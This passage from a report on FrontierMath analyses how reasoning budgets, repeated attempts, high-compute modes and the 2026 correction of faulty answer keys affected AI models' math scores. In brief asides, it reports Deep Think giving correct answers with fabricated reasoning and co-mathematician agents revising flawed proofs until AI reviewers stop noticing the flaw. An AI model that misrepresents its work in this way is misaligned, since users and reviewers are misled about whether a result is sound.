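| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 problems |

Of the 165 problems, 140 were each solved by at least two groups, from which Epoch inferred that models from different companies have similar strengths. Only one problem was unique to GPT-5, but this may be weaker support than it looks, because the hub runs probably included earlier GPT-5 runs, and any problem solved in both sets of runs would not count as unique to either.

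To estimate where the ever-solved share would stop, Epoch started from 57% and added what each source might still contribute. It projected less than one more point from GPT-5 and rounded that up to one. ChatGPT Agent's gains were shrinking by about a point per doubling, from 6.9 to 4.0, so Epoch added six points for further gains of 3, 2 and 1, which brought the total to 64%. It had no comparable series for the other models and assumed they could also add six points, bringing the total to 70%. This total counts the additional problems from each source as if none overlapped. Some surely would, so Epoch put the cap below 70%.

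The assumption about overlap is generous, but the one about shrinking gains may not be. Under the fixed-fraction rule, each of the agent's gains is about 83% of the one before, and the remaining gains add up to about 20 points instead of six. The agent alone would then level off at about 69%, roughly where Epoch put the limit for all models combined. The agent's four doublings are too few to tell which rule is right. The two rules give nearly the same limit for GPT-5, because its gains had already become small. The cap near 50% for GPT-5 is therefore much better supported than the cap of 70% for all models.

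Epoch allowed for faulty problems in up to 10% of the set, which left about 20% that it thought models of the time could not solve. It projected that a single run would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, and proposed checking whether such a gain came from problems that some model had already solved, which would mean better reliability, or from new ones, which would mean that models could solve a wider range of problems. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on the same 290 problems, according to Epoch AI, more than GPT-5 had solved in 32 attempts. That score alone could reflect either kind of gain, since it is below the 57% that models had already solved between them. Tier 4 has a more direct count. Of the 15 problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in the run described in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, 11 were among the 13 that models had solved before, and four were new.

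## High-compute modes and repeated attempts on FrontierMath Tier 4

Between October 2025 and May 2026, tests on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, covered both high-compute modes and repeated attempts by ordinary models. Tier 4 scores below are v1 scores on the 48 private problems unless marked v2. Many of the differences are only one or two problems, so counts are often more informative than percentages.

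### Three high-compute modes in October 2025

Epoch AI first tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy in the companies' web apps, where all three could search the web and run code. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%, v1), Deep Think solved five (10%, v1), and Grok 4 Heavy solved fewer than either.

A one-problem lead on Tier 4 means little, because a grading decision can change a score by that much. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, reports that four evaluators entered the problems into the Gemini app by hand and retried up to ten times when they got no response. They also accepted answers that were clearly right but broke the formatting rules, which added one problem to Deep Think's Tier 4 score.

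GPT-5 Pro then became available through OpenAI's API, so Epoch ran it again in its usual harness. It solved six problems again, but not the same six. The two runs solved eight problems between them, for a pass@2 of 17% (v1), so four problems fell both times and each run had two successes that the other lacked. If the runs were exact repeats, those four disagreements would imply that luck typically moves a single score by about 1.4 problems, or 3 points. (They weren't quite exact repeats, because the web app offered search and the harness did not.)

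Before these tests, models had solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once. Within a few runs, the high-compute modes together solved all eight again and only one new one, which GPT-5 Pro solved in both of its runs. This raised the total ever solved to nine problems, or 19% of the tier (v1).

How much the modes improved on their ordinary versions is harder to determine:

- **Grok 4** scored 2% (v1), a single problem, in July 2025, but API errors affected eight of its 48 attempts, according to Epoch AI.
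- **Gemini 2.5 Pro** allows a comparison on Tiers 1–3. A June 2025 preview scored 10% (v1), while Deep Think scored 29% (v1). API failures cost the preview 21 of the 290 problems, but even if it had solved all of those it would have reached only about 17%.
- **GPT-5** shows no gain at all on the corrected problems, where Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* lists 20% (v2) for Pro and 22% (v2) for the ordinary model, a difference of one problem.

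### Pro and ordinary versions of the same model

The table below compares three later OpenAI models more systematically. Its percentages come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* and *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), and each corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 48. The last column compares API prices.

| Model | Ordinary version (v1) | Pro version (v1) | Extra problems | Pro price per token |
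|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 problems (19%) | 15 problems (31%) | 6 | 12 times as high |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 problems (27%) | 18 problems (38%) | 5 | 12 times as high |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 problems (35%) | 19 problems (40%) | 2 | 6 times as high |

None of these gaps is conclusive on its own. In the most favourable case for GPT-5.4 Pro, it solved every problem the ordinary model solved and five more. Even then, five differences would all favour the same model by chance one time in sixteen. Three gaps in the same direction are more convincing than one, although all three come from the same 48 problems.

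GPT-5.2 Pro and the ordinary GPT-5.2 were also tested differently. Epoch AI ran Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website in January 2026, after the API timed out in its harness, so web search may account for part of Pro's lead. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reproduces an Epoch chart that shows the ordinary GPT-5.2 at 17% (v1) with xhigh effort, one problem below OpenAI's figure. The difference may be a problem that Epoch regraded that month. After fixing faults in two Tier 4 problems, Epoch gave GPT-5.2 credit for one at xhigh effort and for both at the lower "high" setting. Evidently, a model at a higher effort setting does not always solve every problem it could solve at a lower one.

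Leaked solutions probably do not explain GPT-5.2 Pro's score. The model solved 10 of the 20 problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have, but only 5 of the 28 whose solutions OpenAI had.

Pro's advantage shrank from six problems to two over the three models, as the ordinary version gained eight problems and Pro gained four. On Tiers 1–3 the advantage was small throughout, at 2.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 points for GPT-5.5 (both v1). Two explanations fit the scores, and both may be true. The ordinary models may have learned to do much of what Pro's extra computation used to add. Pro may also have been running out of problems that anyone could get right, since Epoch AI later corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven.

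With extra computation, a model can also find a route that the problem's author did not foresee. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggests that it found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Earlier, another contributor had believed that a formula his problem relied on appeared nowhere in the literature, until a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. Such problems are easier than their authors estimated if the model can find the right document, so a success may reflect better search more than longer reasoning.

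Some of GPT-5.2 Pro's successes depended on other shortcuts. The analytic combinatorialist Jay Pantone judged the solutions to two of his problems valid but noted that both used numerical methods he had not intended. By contrast, after GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he proposed a harder version, and the model solved that too. Another author, whose problem was still unsolved, thought models failed because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. If a model makes the same assumption in every run, more runs will not help.

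### One Pro run and ten ordinary runs

In March 2026, Epoch compared two ways of using more compute on GPT-5.4, the Pro version and repeated attempts. The Pro version had scored 38% (v1) in a single run. Epoch ran the ordinary model ten extra times at xhigh effort, and its pass@10 was also 38% (v1). OpenAI's table lists the ordinary model at 27.1% (v1), also at xhigh, which is 13 of 48 problems and so presumably a single run. The ten runs together solved five more problems than that, as did the single Pro run.

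Ten runs of the ordinary model may also have cost about as much as one GPT-5.4 Pro run. Pro's output costs $180 per million tokens, compared with $15 for the ordinary model. If both used the same number of billed tokens per attempt, ten ordinary runs would cost about five-sixths as much as one Pro run. They would be cheaper still by comparison if Pro used more tokens, but the actual ratio can't be determined without token counts.

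Both models scored 38%, but GPT-5.4 Pro submitted one answer per problem, while the ordinary model submitted ten. A user without the answer key who picked one of the ordinary model's ten answers to each problem at random would expect a score near 27%.

GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more compute per answer, and the ten repeated runs of the ordinary model also solved almost the same problems. After these tests, models had solved 20 of the 48 problems (42%) at least once (v1). Pro had solved 18 of those 20, and so had the ten ordinary runs combined, so they had at least 16 in common. The overlap was at most 17, because the ordinary model solved one problem that no other model, including Pro, had solved.

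Repeated attempts rarely solved problems that no other run had solved. Outside these ten runs, models had by then solved 19 problems and never solved the other 29. Ten runs on each of those 29 made 290 attempts, and one succeeded. GPT-5 did similarly on Tiers 1–3, where a thousand additional attempts at ten unsolved problems solved none of them, although some of the problems in both sets were faulty.

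On the solvable Tier 4 problems, retrying helped about as much as it did on the easier tiers, with no sign that the benefit falls off sooner. GPT-5.4's single run solved 72% as many problems as its ten runs together. For GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3, an average run solved 69% as many as eight runs together. The Tier 4 figure is imprecise because luck could easily have changed the single run's score by one or two problems, which would put the share anywhere from about 60% to 80%.

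Grading only the final answer can make repeated attempts look better than they are. In its evaluation of Deep Think, Epoch posed two difficult problems from the 2024 IMO ten times each and judged the full reasoning. On the first, Deep Think gave the correct number in four attempts, each time with completely incorrect reasoning. In one attempt at the second, it found an example that achieved the right value but invented a result in place of a proof. Epoch counted neither problem as solved, but an answer-only grader would have counted the first, and probably the second, as solved under pass@10. FrontierMath's answers are harder to guess than a small integer, so the effect should be weaker there, but Pantone's problems show that numerical shortcuts can work on Tier 4 too.

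Epoch also gave GPT-5.4 Pro the unsolved problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, and it solved none of them. On one problem it made some new observations, but the problem's author had anticipated observations of that kind and considered them relatively uninteresting.

### Eleven attempts at one problem

The only success among the 290 attempts came on a problem by Bartosz Naskręcki. This report earlier cited his analysis of eleven runs as evidence that the steps of a proof are not independent. In that analysis, he says he submitted the problem to Tier 4, but he describes the model only as a frontier language model that can execute code. He identifies it as GPT-5.4 in posts reproduced in Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*. This agrees with Epoch's report that GPT-5.4 solved his problem in one of the ten extra runs at xhigh effort. The eleventh run was presumably the ordinary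 model's original benchmark run.

The problem, from arithmetic algebraic geometry, is to find the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects. According to Garry's List, Naskręcki had proved the underlying result about eight years earlier in an unpublished paper. He then made the problem harder for the benchmark and checked that o4-mini could not solve it at high effort. His official solution has seven steps, and the table shows how far the ten failed runs got with each.

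| Step | Found in full | Found in part | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify a lower-dimensional structure | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Compute a key numerical invariant | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 4. Derive explicit auxiliary objects | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 5. Express the count in terms of those objects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Determine which subsets satisfy the constraints | 2 | 4 | 4 |
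| 7. Use symmetry to simplify the final calculation | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Together, the failed runs completed steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 but only parts of steps 3, 5 and 7, so combining their results would still have left three gaps. The best of them, the ninth, completed four steps, made progress on two more and missed only the last one entirely. Because FrontierMath marks only the final answer as right or wrong, this run received no credit, the same as a run that got almost nowhere. It would probably have earned some points under an IMO marking scheme, which gives partial credit. Part of the difference between olympiad and FrontierMath curves could therefore come from the grading.

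This problem counts towards GPT-5.4's pass@10 of 38%, but a user would have struggled to find the right answer among the attempts. Two runs answered zero because they wrongly took the vanishing of one component of the answer to mean that there were no cases to count. Three runs extrapolated from small cases, and their guesses were all between 6.4% and 6.8% too high. The other five failures submitted code that gave wrong results. Majority voting would have rejected the correct answer, because it appeared once and zero appeared twice. Choosing by confidence, the other usual method, would not have helped either, since the successful run described its own result as "our best guess".

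Naskręcki wrote that the model tried a slightly different tactic each time and that only one run reached the critical conclusion. He was impressed by that run, which used a summation trick to avoid the most advanced machinery. One success in eleven runs is compatible with a true success rate from 0.2% to 41%, so it is weak evidence of how many attempts a second success would take.

Tokens may not have been the only limit. The model could not run its code for the case in question during the session, so it could not check the final number before submitting it. Epoch's harness stops Python code after 30 seconds, and a longer time limit might have helped some runs more than extra reasoning would. The number of tokens used is also uncertain. The document gives roughly 100,000 or more reasoning tokens per run. Naskręcki's estimate, as reported by Garry's List, is 5 to 15 million for all eleven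 runs. That is 450,000 to 1.4 million per run on average, and the upper end exceeds the harness's limit of one million.

The document should be read with some caution because Naskręcki described it as a semi-automatic summary. It gives one point for a full step and half a point for a partial one, and reports an average of 2.2 out of seven for the ten failed runs, but applying the same rule to its own table gives 2.9. Runs that submitted code got further, and the document concludes that writing code leads to better reasoning. The causation could easily run the other way, since the model has more to program when it has worked out more of the problem.

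### Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind workbench for mathematicians. Its agents share their discoveries, which independent attempts cannot do. A main coordinating agent agrees on goals with the user and opens several lines of work. Each has its own coordinator, which can call on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. The agents keep their work, including records of failed approaches, in a shared file system. Each line of work ends in a written report, which the AI reviewers must all approve before the coordinator can mark the work as finished. If the reviewers keep rejecting the report, the coordinator can pass the problem to the main coordinator, which can ask the user for help.

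For benchmarks, the developers set the system up to work without a user. It received the problem with the single goal of solving it and had to return one final answer. On FrontierMath it had up to 48 hours per problem, with no limit on tokens or model calls, and most attempts finished well within that time. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers did not see the problems or watch the system work.

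The co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 problems, or 48% (v1). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model on which it mainly runs, had scored 19% (v1), or nine problems, though OpenAI's table lists 16.7%, or eight. A difference of 14 problems is much too large to attribute to luck. The system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved and missed two that at least one had. Earlier systems must therefore have solved 22 between them, one fewer than the co-mathematician solved in a single run. Its three new solutions raised the number of problems solved by at least one system to 25 of 48, or 52% (v1).

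Comparing the co-mathematician with Gemini 3.1 Pro does not isolate the effect of a larger budget, because the two systems also had different tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in Epoch's harness, with a token limit and short Python runs that saved nothing. The co-mathematician could search the literature, build up a library of code over many hours and run programs in parallel on separate machines. Its proof agent could also call Gemini Deep Think, so some of its gains may come from a high-compute mode that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not use for its 19% score.

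Zheng and colleagues give three examples from an internal set of 100 research-level problems, on which the system did much better than a single call to either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Deep Think:

- For a tiling problem, it translated the question into a large logical formula and gave that to a standard solver. The two models working alone attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was far harder.
- For a problem in representation theory, it looked up the exact statements of theorems in the relevant papers. The models alone tried more general theorems and could not match their conditions to the problem.
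- For a problem in combinatorics, its reviewers caught several logical errors, similar to ones the other models had made, and the agents corrected them.

The first gain depended on a persistent workspace for code and the second on access to papers. Only the third came mainly from more reasoning about the same material. A fair test of the reasoning budget's effect would give Gemini 3.1 Pro the same tools and vary the number of tokens.

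Retries alone would probably not have raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's count from nine problems to the 23 that the co-mathematician solved with one answer per problem. Ten attempts raised GPT-5.4's count by a factor of about 1.4. The same factor would bring Gemini 3.1 Pro to only 12 or 13, even with an answer key to pick out the successes. The factor may not carry over because GPT-5.4 is a different model, but it would have to be almost twice as large to reach 23.

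The co-mathematician's budget is also hard to state. Zheng and colleagues say the system probably costs more to run than those Epoch had tested before. They compare the number of model and tool calls in one attempt to a long software-engineering session with an AI assistant, but they don't report token counts or dollar costs. Its 48% is a single result at an unknown budget, so it doesn't show whether the system would have done as well in six hours or better in a week.

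More time would not always have helped. An agent that cannot repair a flawed argument sometimes revises it over repeated reviews until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw, though Zheng and colleagues call this rare. In other cases the agents and reviewers never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round of revision. Independent attempts avoid this pattern, which is known as a "death spiral".

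## The 2026 correction of FrontierMath and the scores that followed

The AI co-mathematician's 48% was one of the last major results on the original FrontierMath problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review of Tiers 1–4 had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but it held back new scores until people had checked them. The Chinese technology news outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch then ran its own audit, in which GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspicious problems and mathematicians checked each one.

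Epoch AI released the corrected benchmark, v2, on 12 June.

| Set | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Unchanged | Problems in v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 172 (57%) | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 31 (62%) | 43 |

Epoch changed or removed 42% of the problems, more than the third that the review had flagged by May. The hardest problems were no more error-prone than the rest. Epoch found faults in 38% of Tier 4 problems and 43% of those in the easier tiers, a difference that could easily be due to chance because Tier 4 has only 50 problems.

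### How a faulty problem hides a success

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". In January 2026, Epoch had already fixed three faults that show what such errors can look like.

One error was in the grading program for a Tier 4 problem. GPT-5.2 at medium, high and xhigh effort, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5 Pro had all answered correctly but received no credit. The second was in the wording of another Tier 4 problem, so regrading the old answers would not have helped. Epoch AI corrected the wording and gave the problem again to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it. The third was in a public sample problem, whose wording did not match the question its author had meant to ask. Several models had correctly answered the question as written. Epoch left those scores unchanged because the sample problems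 are only illustrative.

The grading fault shows most clearly how benchmark errors can distort studies of reasoning budgets. A chart of GPT-5.2's results on that problem would have shown zero at medium, high and xhigh effort, although the model had solved it at all three. More reasoning makes a correct answer more likely, but that answer is still marked wrong if the key is wrong. In the formula for pass@N, pᵢ is the chance of matching the key, so it is close to zero for a problem with a wrong key, however easily the system solves it. A bigger budget could even lower the score if the model repeats the problem author's mistake when it reasons briefly but avoids it when it reasons for longer.

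Suppose a share f of the problems is faulty, no system ever matches a wrong key, and the faults are spread evenly over easy and hard problems. Then

measured score = (1 − f) × score on the sound problems

If 43% of the problems are faulty (f = 0.43), a perfect system scores 57%. If doubling the budget adds 10 points on the sound problems, the measured gain is 5.7 points. Every gain shrinks by the same factor, so the curve levels off at a lower score but at the same budget as it would without the faulty problems. Faulty problems can therefore make performance on research mathematics seem to plateau at a lower level than it really does.

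### The same models before and after

According to Epoch, all scores rose on v2 and the ranking of models stayed similar. The size of the increase varied by model. Of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in v1, Epoch removed seven and corrected between 10 and 12 (up to two of the corrections may have been to the public problems). About 30 were sound from the start, which put the ceiling for v1 scores between 60% and 65%. The third column below assumes that every problem solved on v1 was one of those 30.

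| System | Tier 4, v1 | Estimated share of sound v1 problems | Tier 4, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 of 48 (15%) | 23% | 8 of 41 (20%) |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 57% | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 (48%) | 77% | about 31 of 41 (76%) |

GPT-5 Pro's seven problems include the one Epoch credited in January. GPT-5.5's v2 score of 72.5% comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). That equals 29 of 40 problems, so one of the 41 presumably went unscored. The co-mathematician's score was reported as 76%, and its count of 31 is inferred from that percentage.

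The faulty problems account for the whole change in the scores of GPT-5 Pro and the co-mathematician, which both did about as well on v2 as on the sound part of v1. GPT-5.5's increase is harder to explain. If it had solved the corrected problems at the same rate as the sound ones, it would have solved about seven of them and scored near 59%. To reach 29 problems through the corrections alone, it would have had to solve all 12 corrected problems and the same 17 it had solved before.

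The audit may have favoured GPT-5.5, which helped with the screening. If a model flags problems where its answer differs from the answer key, the audit will mostly find errors in problems that this model can solve. The v2 score may also come from a new run that scored higher by chance or used better settings. Epoch's corrections alone did not double GPT-5.5's score.

The audit also affects how to interpret GPT-5.4's single success in 290 attempts at the 29 Tier 4 problems that no other run had solved. If no model ever matched a faulty answer key, 17 to 19 of those problems were faulty, and only 100 to 120 of the attempts could have earned credit. The gain from retrying was also larger than it looked. Going from 13 problems solved in one run to 18 across ten runs is a rise of 10 percentage points on all 48 problems, but 17 points on the roughly 30 sound ones.

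### Rereading the caps of 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* allowed for errors in up to 10% of Tiers 1–3. In the 2026 correction, 43% of the problems needed changes, more than four times that allowance. The remaining 57% equals the share of problems that models had solved at least once by October 2025. These may not be the same problems, so the match does not show that models had already solved every problem with a correct key, or that the estimated cap was the ceiling of the test.

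Equal shares do not prove that, because two sets that each cover 57% of a test can have as little as 14% of it in common. But there is good reason to expect much more overlap, because FrontierMath's answers are long and specific, so a model would rarely match a wrong one. If no model had ever matched a wrong answer, nearly all the sound private problems would have been solved by October 2025.

Later results make this hard to believe in full. Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model from June 2026, still missed about 37 of the 285 private problems in the corrected Tiers 1–3. If older models had solved nearly every sound problem, Fable 5's failures should mostly be among the 113 to 123 private problems that Epoch had corrected, and it would have failed almost a third of those. That could happen if Fable 5 was unreliable on problems that older models had solved only occasionally, or if the corrected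 problems were unusually hard. A simpler explanation is that older models had solved some of the problems that Epoch later corrected, for instance by reading a badly worded statement as its author intended. v1's ceiling would then have been somewhat above 57%.

Epoch AI could settle this by comparing its list of faulty problems with its list of solved ones. As of late November 2026, *AI in math*, Epoch's index of its publications on the subject, includes no such analysis.

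Even without it, the correction considerably changes how to interpret GPT-5's 32 runs. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in an average run and 46% in at least one of the 32. Counting only the roughly 167 private problems that were sound, those figures become about 51% and 80%, and a cap of 50% on v1 would become a cap of about 87%. These are upper estimates, because some of GPT-5's successes may have been on problems that Epoch later corrected. The gains still shrink with each doubling of the number of runs, and by the same proportion as before. But a curve would be expected to flatten between 80% and 90% on any test that a model can mostly solve, including an olympiad set.

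After the correction, GPT-5's 1,000 failed extra attempts at ten unsolved problems provide very little evidence of what it could do with more attempts. If models never matched a faulty answer key, at least 118 of the 125 problems from which Epoch drew the ten were faulty, and the odds were better than even that all ten were. Even if models had solved a third of the faulty problems, almost two-thirds of the 125 would still have been faulty, and most of the 1,000 attempts would probably have been wasted.

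Epoch's forecast of a 70% score in the first half of 2026 fared better than its cap. On v1, a 70% score required 203 correct answers, but at most 172 private problems were sound. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% in March looked well short of the forecast but was equivalent to roughly 87% of the sound problems. On v2, Fable 5 scored well above 70% before the end of June.

### From Fable 5 to a perfect score

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both parts of the benchmark when Epoch released v2, scoring 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. On 9 July, OpenAI published scores for its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna (from largest to smallest), and for some earlier models.

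| Model | Tiers 1–3 (v2) | Tier 4 (v2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 83% | 6 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 87.8% | −0.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.3% | 72.5% | 12.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 84.9% | 68.3% | 16.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 56.1% | 23.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 58.5% | 20.1 points |

The six models scored within about 10 points of each other on Tiers 1–3 but were 32 points apart on Tier 4. With the answer keys corrected, the difficulty labels evidently reflected real differences, since Tier 4 was much harder than the other tiers for the weaker models. Fable 5 did equally well on Tier 4 and Tiers 1–3, which suggests that Tier 4 was already becoming less useful for distinguishing the best systems.

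The next jump came with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 40 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4 (v2), or 97.6%, and describes the benchmark as saturated. Epoch AI lists the same score, from a run that began on 30 August. The table shows selected models from Epoch AI's list, each at the setting that gave its best score.

| Model | Effort setting | Run began or recorded (2026) | Tier 4 (v2) |
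|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | max | 29 September | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 30 August | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 22 September | 95.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | max | 22 September | 90.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | max | 1 September | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | max | 29 September | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 13 October | 78.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | max | 22 September | 56.1% |
| Kimi K3 | max | 17 July | 39.0% |
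| Mistral Large 4 | high | 12 October | 26.8% |

On 12 September, 量子位 reported that Astra had solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved before, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Astra's own score was below 100% because the claim counts every run of every model, and Astra failed a different problem in its benchmark run. Epoch's result for GPT-6.1 Sol supports the report, since a run with a perfect score solves every private problem that Epoch graded. (Opus 5.5's 95.0% and GPT-6 Sol's 90.0% are fractions of 40 problems, so Epoch does not always grade all 41.)

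Jay Pantone wrote the last problem to be solved. GPT-5.2 Pro had used numerical shortcuts to solve two of his other problems, but he said this solution was quite close to his own. Between them, models had taken fourteen months to solve all of Tier 4. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and all models together had solved three problems, partly by making correct but unjustified assumptions. Epoch had suggested on its sample problems page that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

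Saturation also gives some assurance that the corrected answer keys are right, because a problem that a model has solved probably has the right key. Models have solved every problem in Tier 4, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 89% on Tiers 1–3 left about 31 problems unsolved, some of which may be faulty rather than hard.

### Effort settings on a nearly full test

GPT-6 Astra's result at medium effort is the most informative one for reasoning budgets. Astra scored 97.6% at medium effort, and OpenAI's table lists the same figure as its highest score at any effort setting, so no higher setting did better. But a higher setting could have added at most one problem, or 2.4 points, and luck alone typically changes such a model's score on a single run by up to about one problem.

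By a rough calculation, one run at each of two budgets can show a statistically significant gain on a set of 41 problems only if the smaller budget scores no more than 85%, leaving at least six problems unsolved. If the larger budget solves six problems that the smaller one missed and loses none, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result one time in 32, which is below the usual 5% threshold. Five problems would not be enough. Fable 5 had already scored above 85% in June.

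Repeating the runs would reduce the effect of luck but would not create room for higher scores. A perfect score does not show that a model would solve every problem of this kind, because a model with a 93% chance of solving each of 41 problems would get all of them right about one time in twenty.

Reporting only the best setting can also inflate a model's score. Suppose a model is equally good at five settings and its results vary between runs as much as GPT-5's did on Tiers 1–3. On 41 problems, luck would typically move each score by about 3.6 points, and the best of the five would be about four points above the average. A chart of all five scores could easily show medium effort on top even if the settings made no real difference.

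A change of model version can affect scores more than the effort setting does. Epoch tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max on Tier 4 (v2) at xhigh effort. The August version scored 46.3% and the September version scored 34.1%, a difference of five problems. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 17.1%, also at xhigh, while the earlier Grok 4.6 had scored 31.7%. Comparing effort settings is therefore safe only within one version of a model, ideally with several runs at each setting and a count of the tokens used.

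In July, OpenAI introduced an "ultra" setting that runs four agents in parallel by default. It charted the improvement over a single agent on web research, cybersecurity and command-line tasks, but published no ultra score for FrontierMath.

The corrected benchmark can still measure how much a larger reasoning budget helps, on Tiers 1–3 and, for weaker models, on Tier 4. Tiers 1–3 has 285 private problems, so six problems amount to only 2.1 points, and even a model at 89% has room for a measurable gain if the remaining answer keys are right. On Tier 4, weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna (56%) and Kimi K3 (39%) have many solvable problems left. For the strongest models, lowering the Tier 4 budget until the score starts to fall would be more useful than raising it, because it would show how few tokens they need.

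## The UK AI Security Institute's sweep of token budgets

Few of the tests so far changed only the budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, came closer to doing so. They ran six models in one harness with token budgets far above the usual ones. Three models came from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The benchmarks included FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the medical benchmark HealthBench.

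### How the sweep worked

On FrontierMath, each run could use up to 10 million tokens, ten times the limit in Epoch AI's harness. This exceeded the context window of every model in the study, so whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace its earlier work. The model could also use Python and a command line, with up to three minutes per tool call instead of Epoch's 30 seconds.

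After the model submitted an answer, the harness prompted it to consider whether its approach was likely to be correct, and then to refine the answer or try something substantially different. The harness allowed up to 999 submissions. To prevent endless repetition, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the submissions and stopped the run if it judged three or more in a row to be equivalent.

Each model made five runs per problem under each of two conditions. In the first, the harness reported to the model whether each submission was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. In the second, it reported only that the answer had been saved. In both, a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later submitted a different answer. These scores therefore differ from Epoch's pass@1, which allows one answer per attempt.

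McFadyen and colleagues used the same runs to calculate the score at every budget. Their score at one million tokens, for example, is the share of runs that had produced a correct answer by that point, so the curve can never fall. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cautions in a July 2026 note on capability metrics that such a curve matches one from separate runs only if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on how much budget it expects to have. In Epoch's harness, the model is told its limit and must answer well before reaching it, so it might answer sooner, and might do better or worse at one million tokens than the AISI curve suggests.

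### FrontierMath up to 10 million tokens

Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million increased the average FrontierMath score by 11.7 percentage points. The paper reports the gains directly, and the other figures below are calculated from its published averages.

| | Told whether answers were right | Not told | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 360 | 360 | 720 |
| Solved within 1 million tokens | 52.8% | 48.9% | 50.8% |
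| Solved within 10 million tokens | 64.7% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| Gain | 11.9 points | 11.4 points | 11.7 points |
| First submission correct | 57.2% | 55.0% | 56.1% |
| Runs that used all 10 million tokens | 18 | 21 | 39 |

The gain corresponds to 84 runs that first succeeded after one million tokens. Extra submissions cannot explain all of them, because only 46 runs in the whole experiment succeeded on a second or later submission. At least 38 of them therefore used more than a million tokens before making their first submission, which was correct. Epoch's harness would have made them answer much earlier.

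The gain varied a lot between models. McFadyen and colleagues report it as 11.7 ± 11.0 points. If the second number is the standard deviation across models, as seems likely, some models gained almost nothing and others more than 20 points. They plot each model's curve but don't list the values. The curves for the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened earliest, while later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets. This difference was somewhat weaker when the models got no feedback.

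Here, "flattened" means that growth over the last doubling, from 5 to 10 million tokens, was what McFadyen and colleagues called weak, or slower than one point per tenfold increase in budget. Each model made only 60 FrontierMath runs under each condition, so a single success in that last doubling, even a lucky one, adds 1.7 points, a rate of 5.5 points per tenfold increase. A curve therefore counts as flat only if no run first succeeded between 5 and 10 million tokens.

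Only 39 of the 720 runs used their whole budget, and most of the failures ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. Of the 127 failed runs with feedback, 109 ended this way even though the harness had reported that the answer was wrong. The older models' plateaus are therefore partly a result of the rule that stopped a run after three identical answers. Without the rule, a model might eventually have tried something else, though repeating a wrong answer three times makes that less likely.

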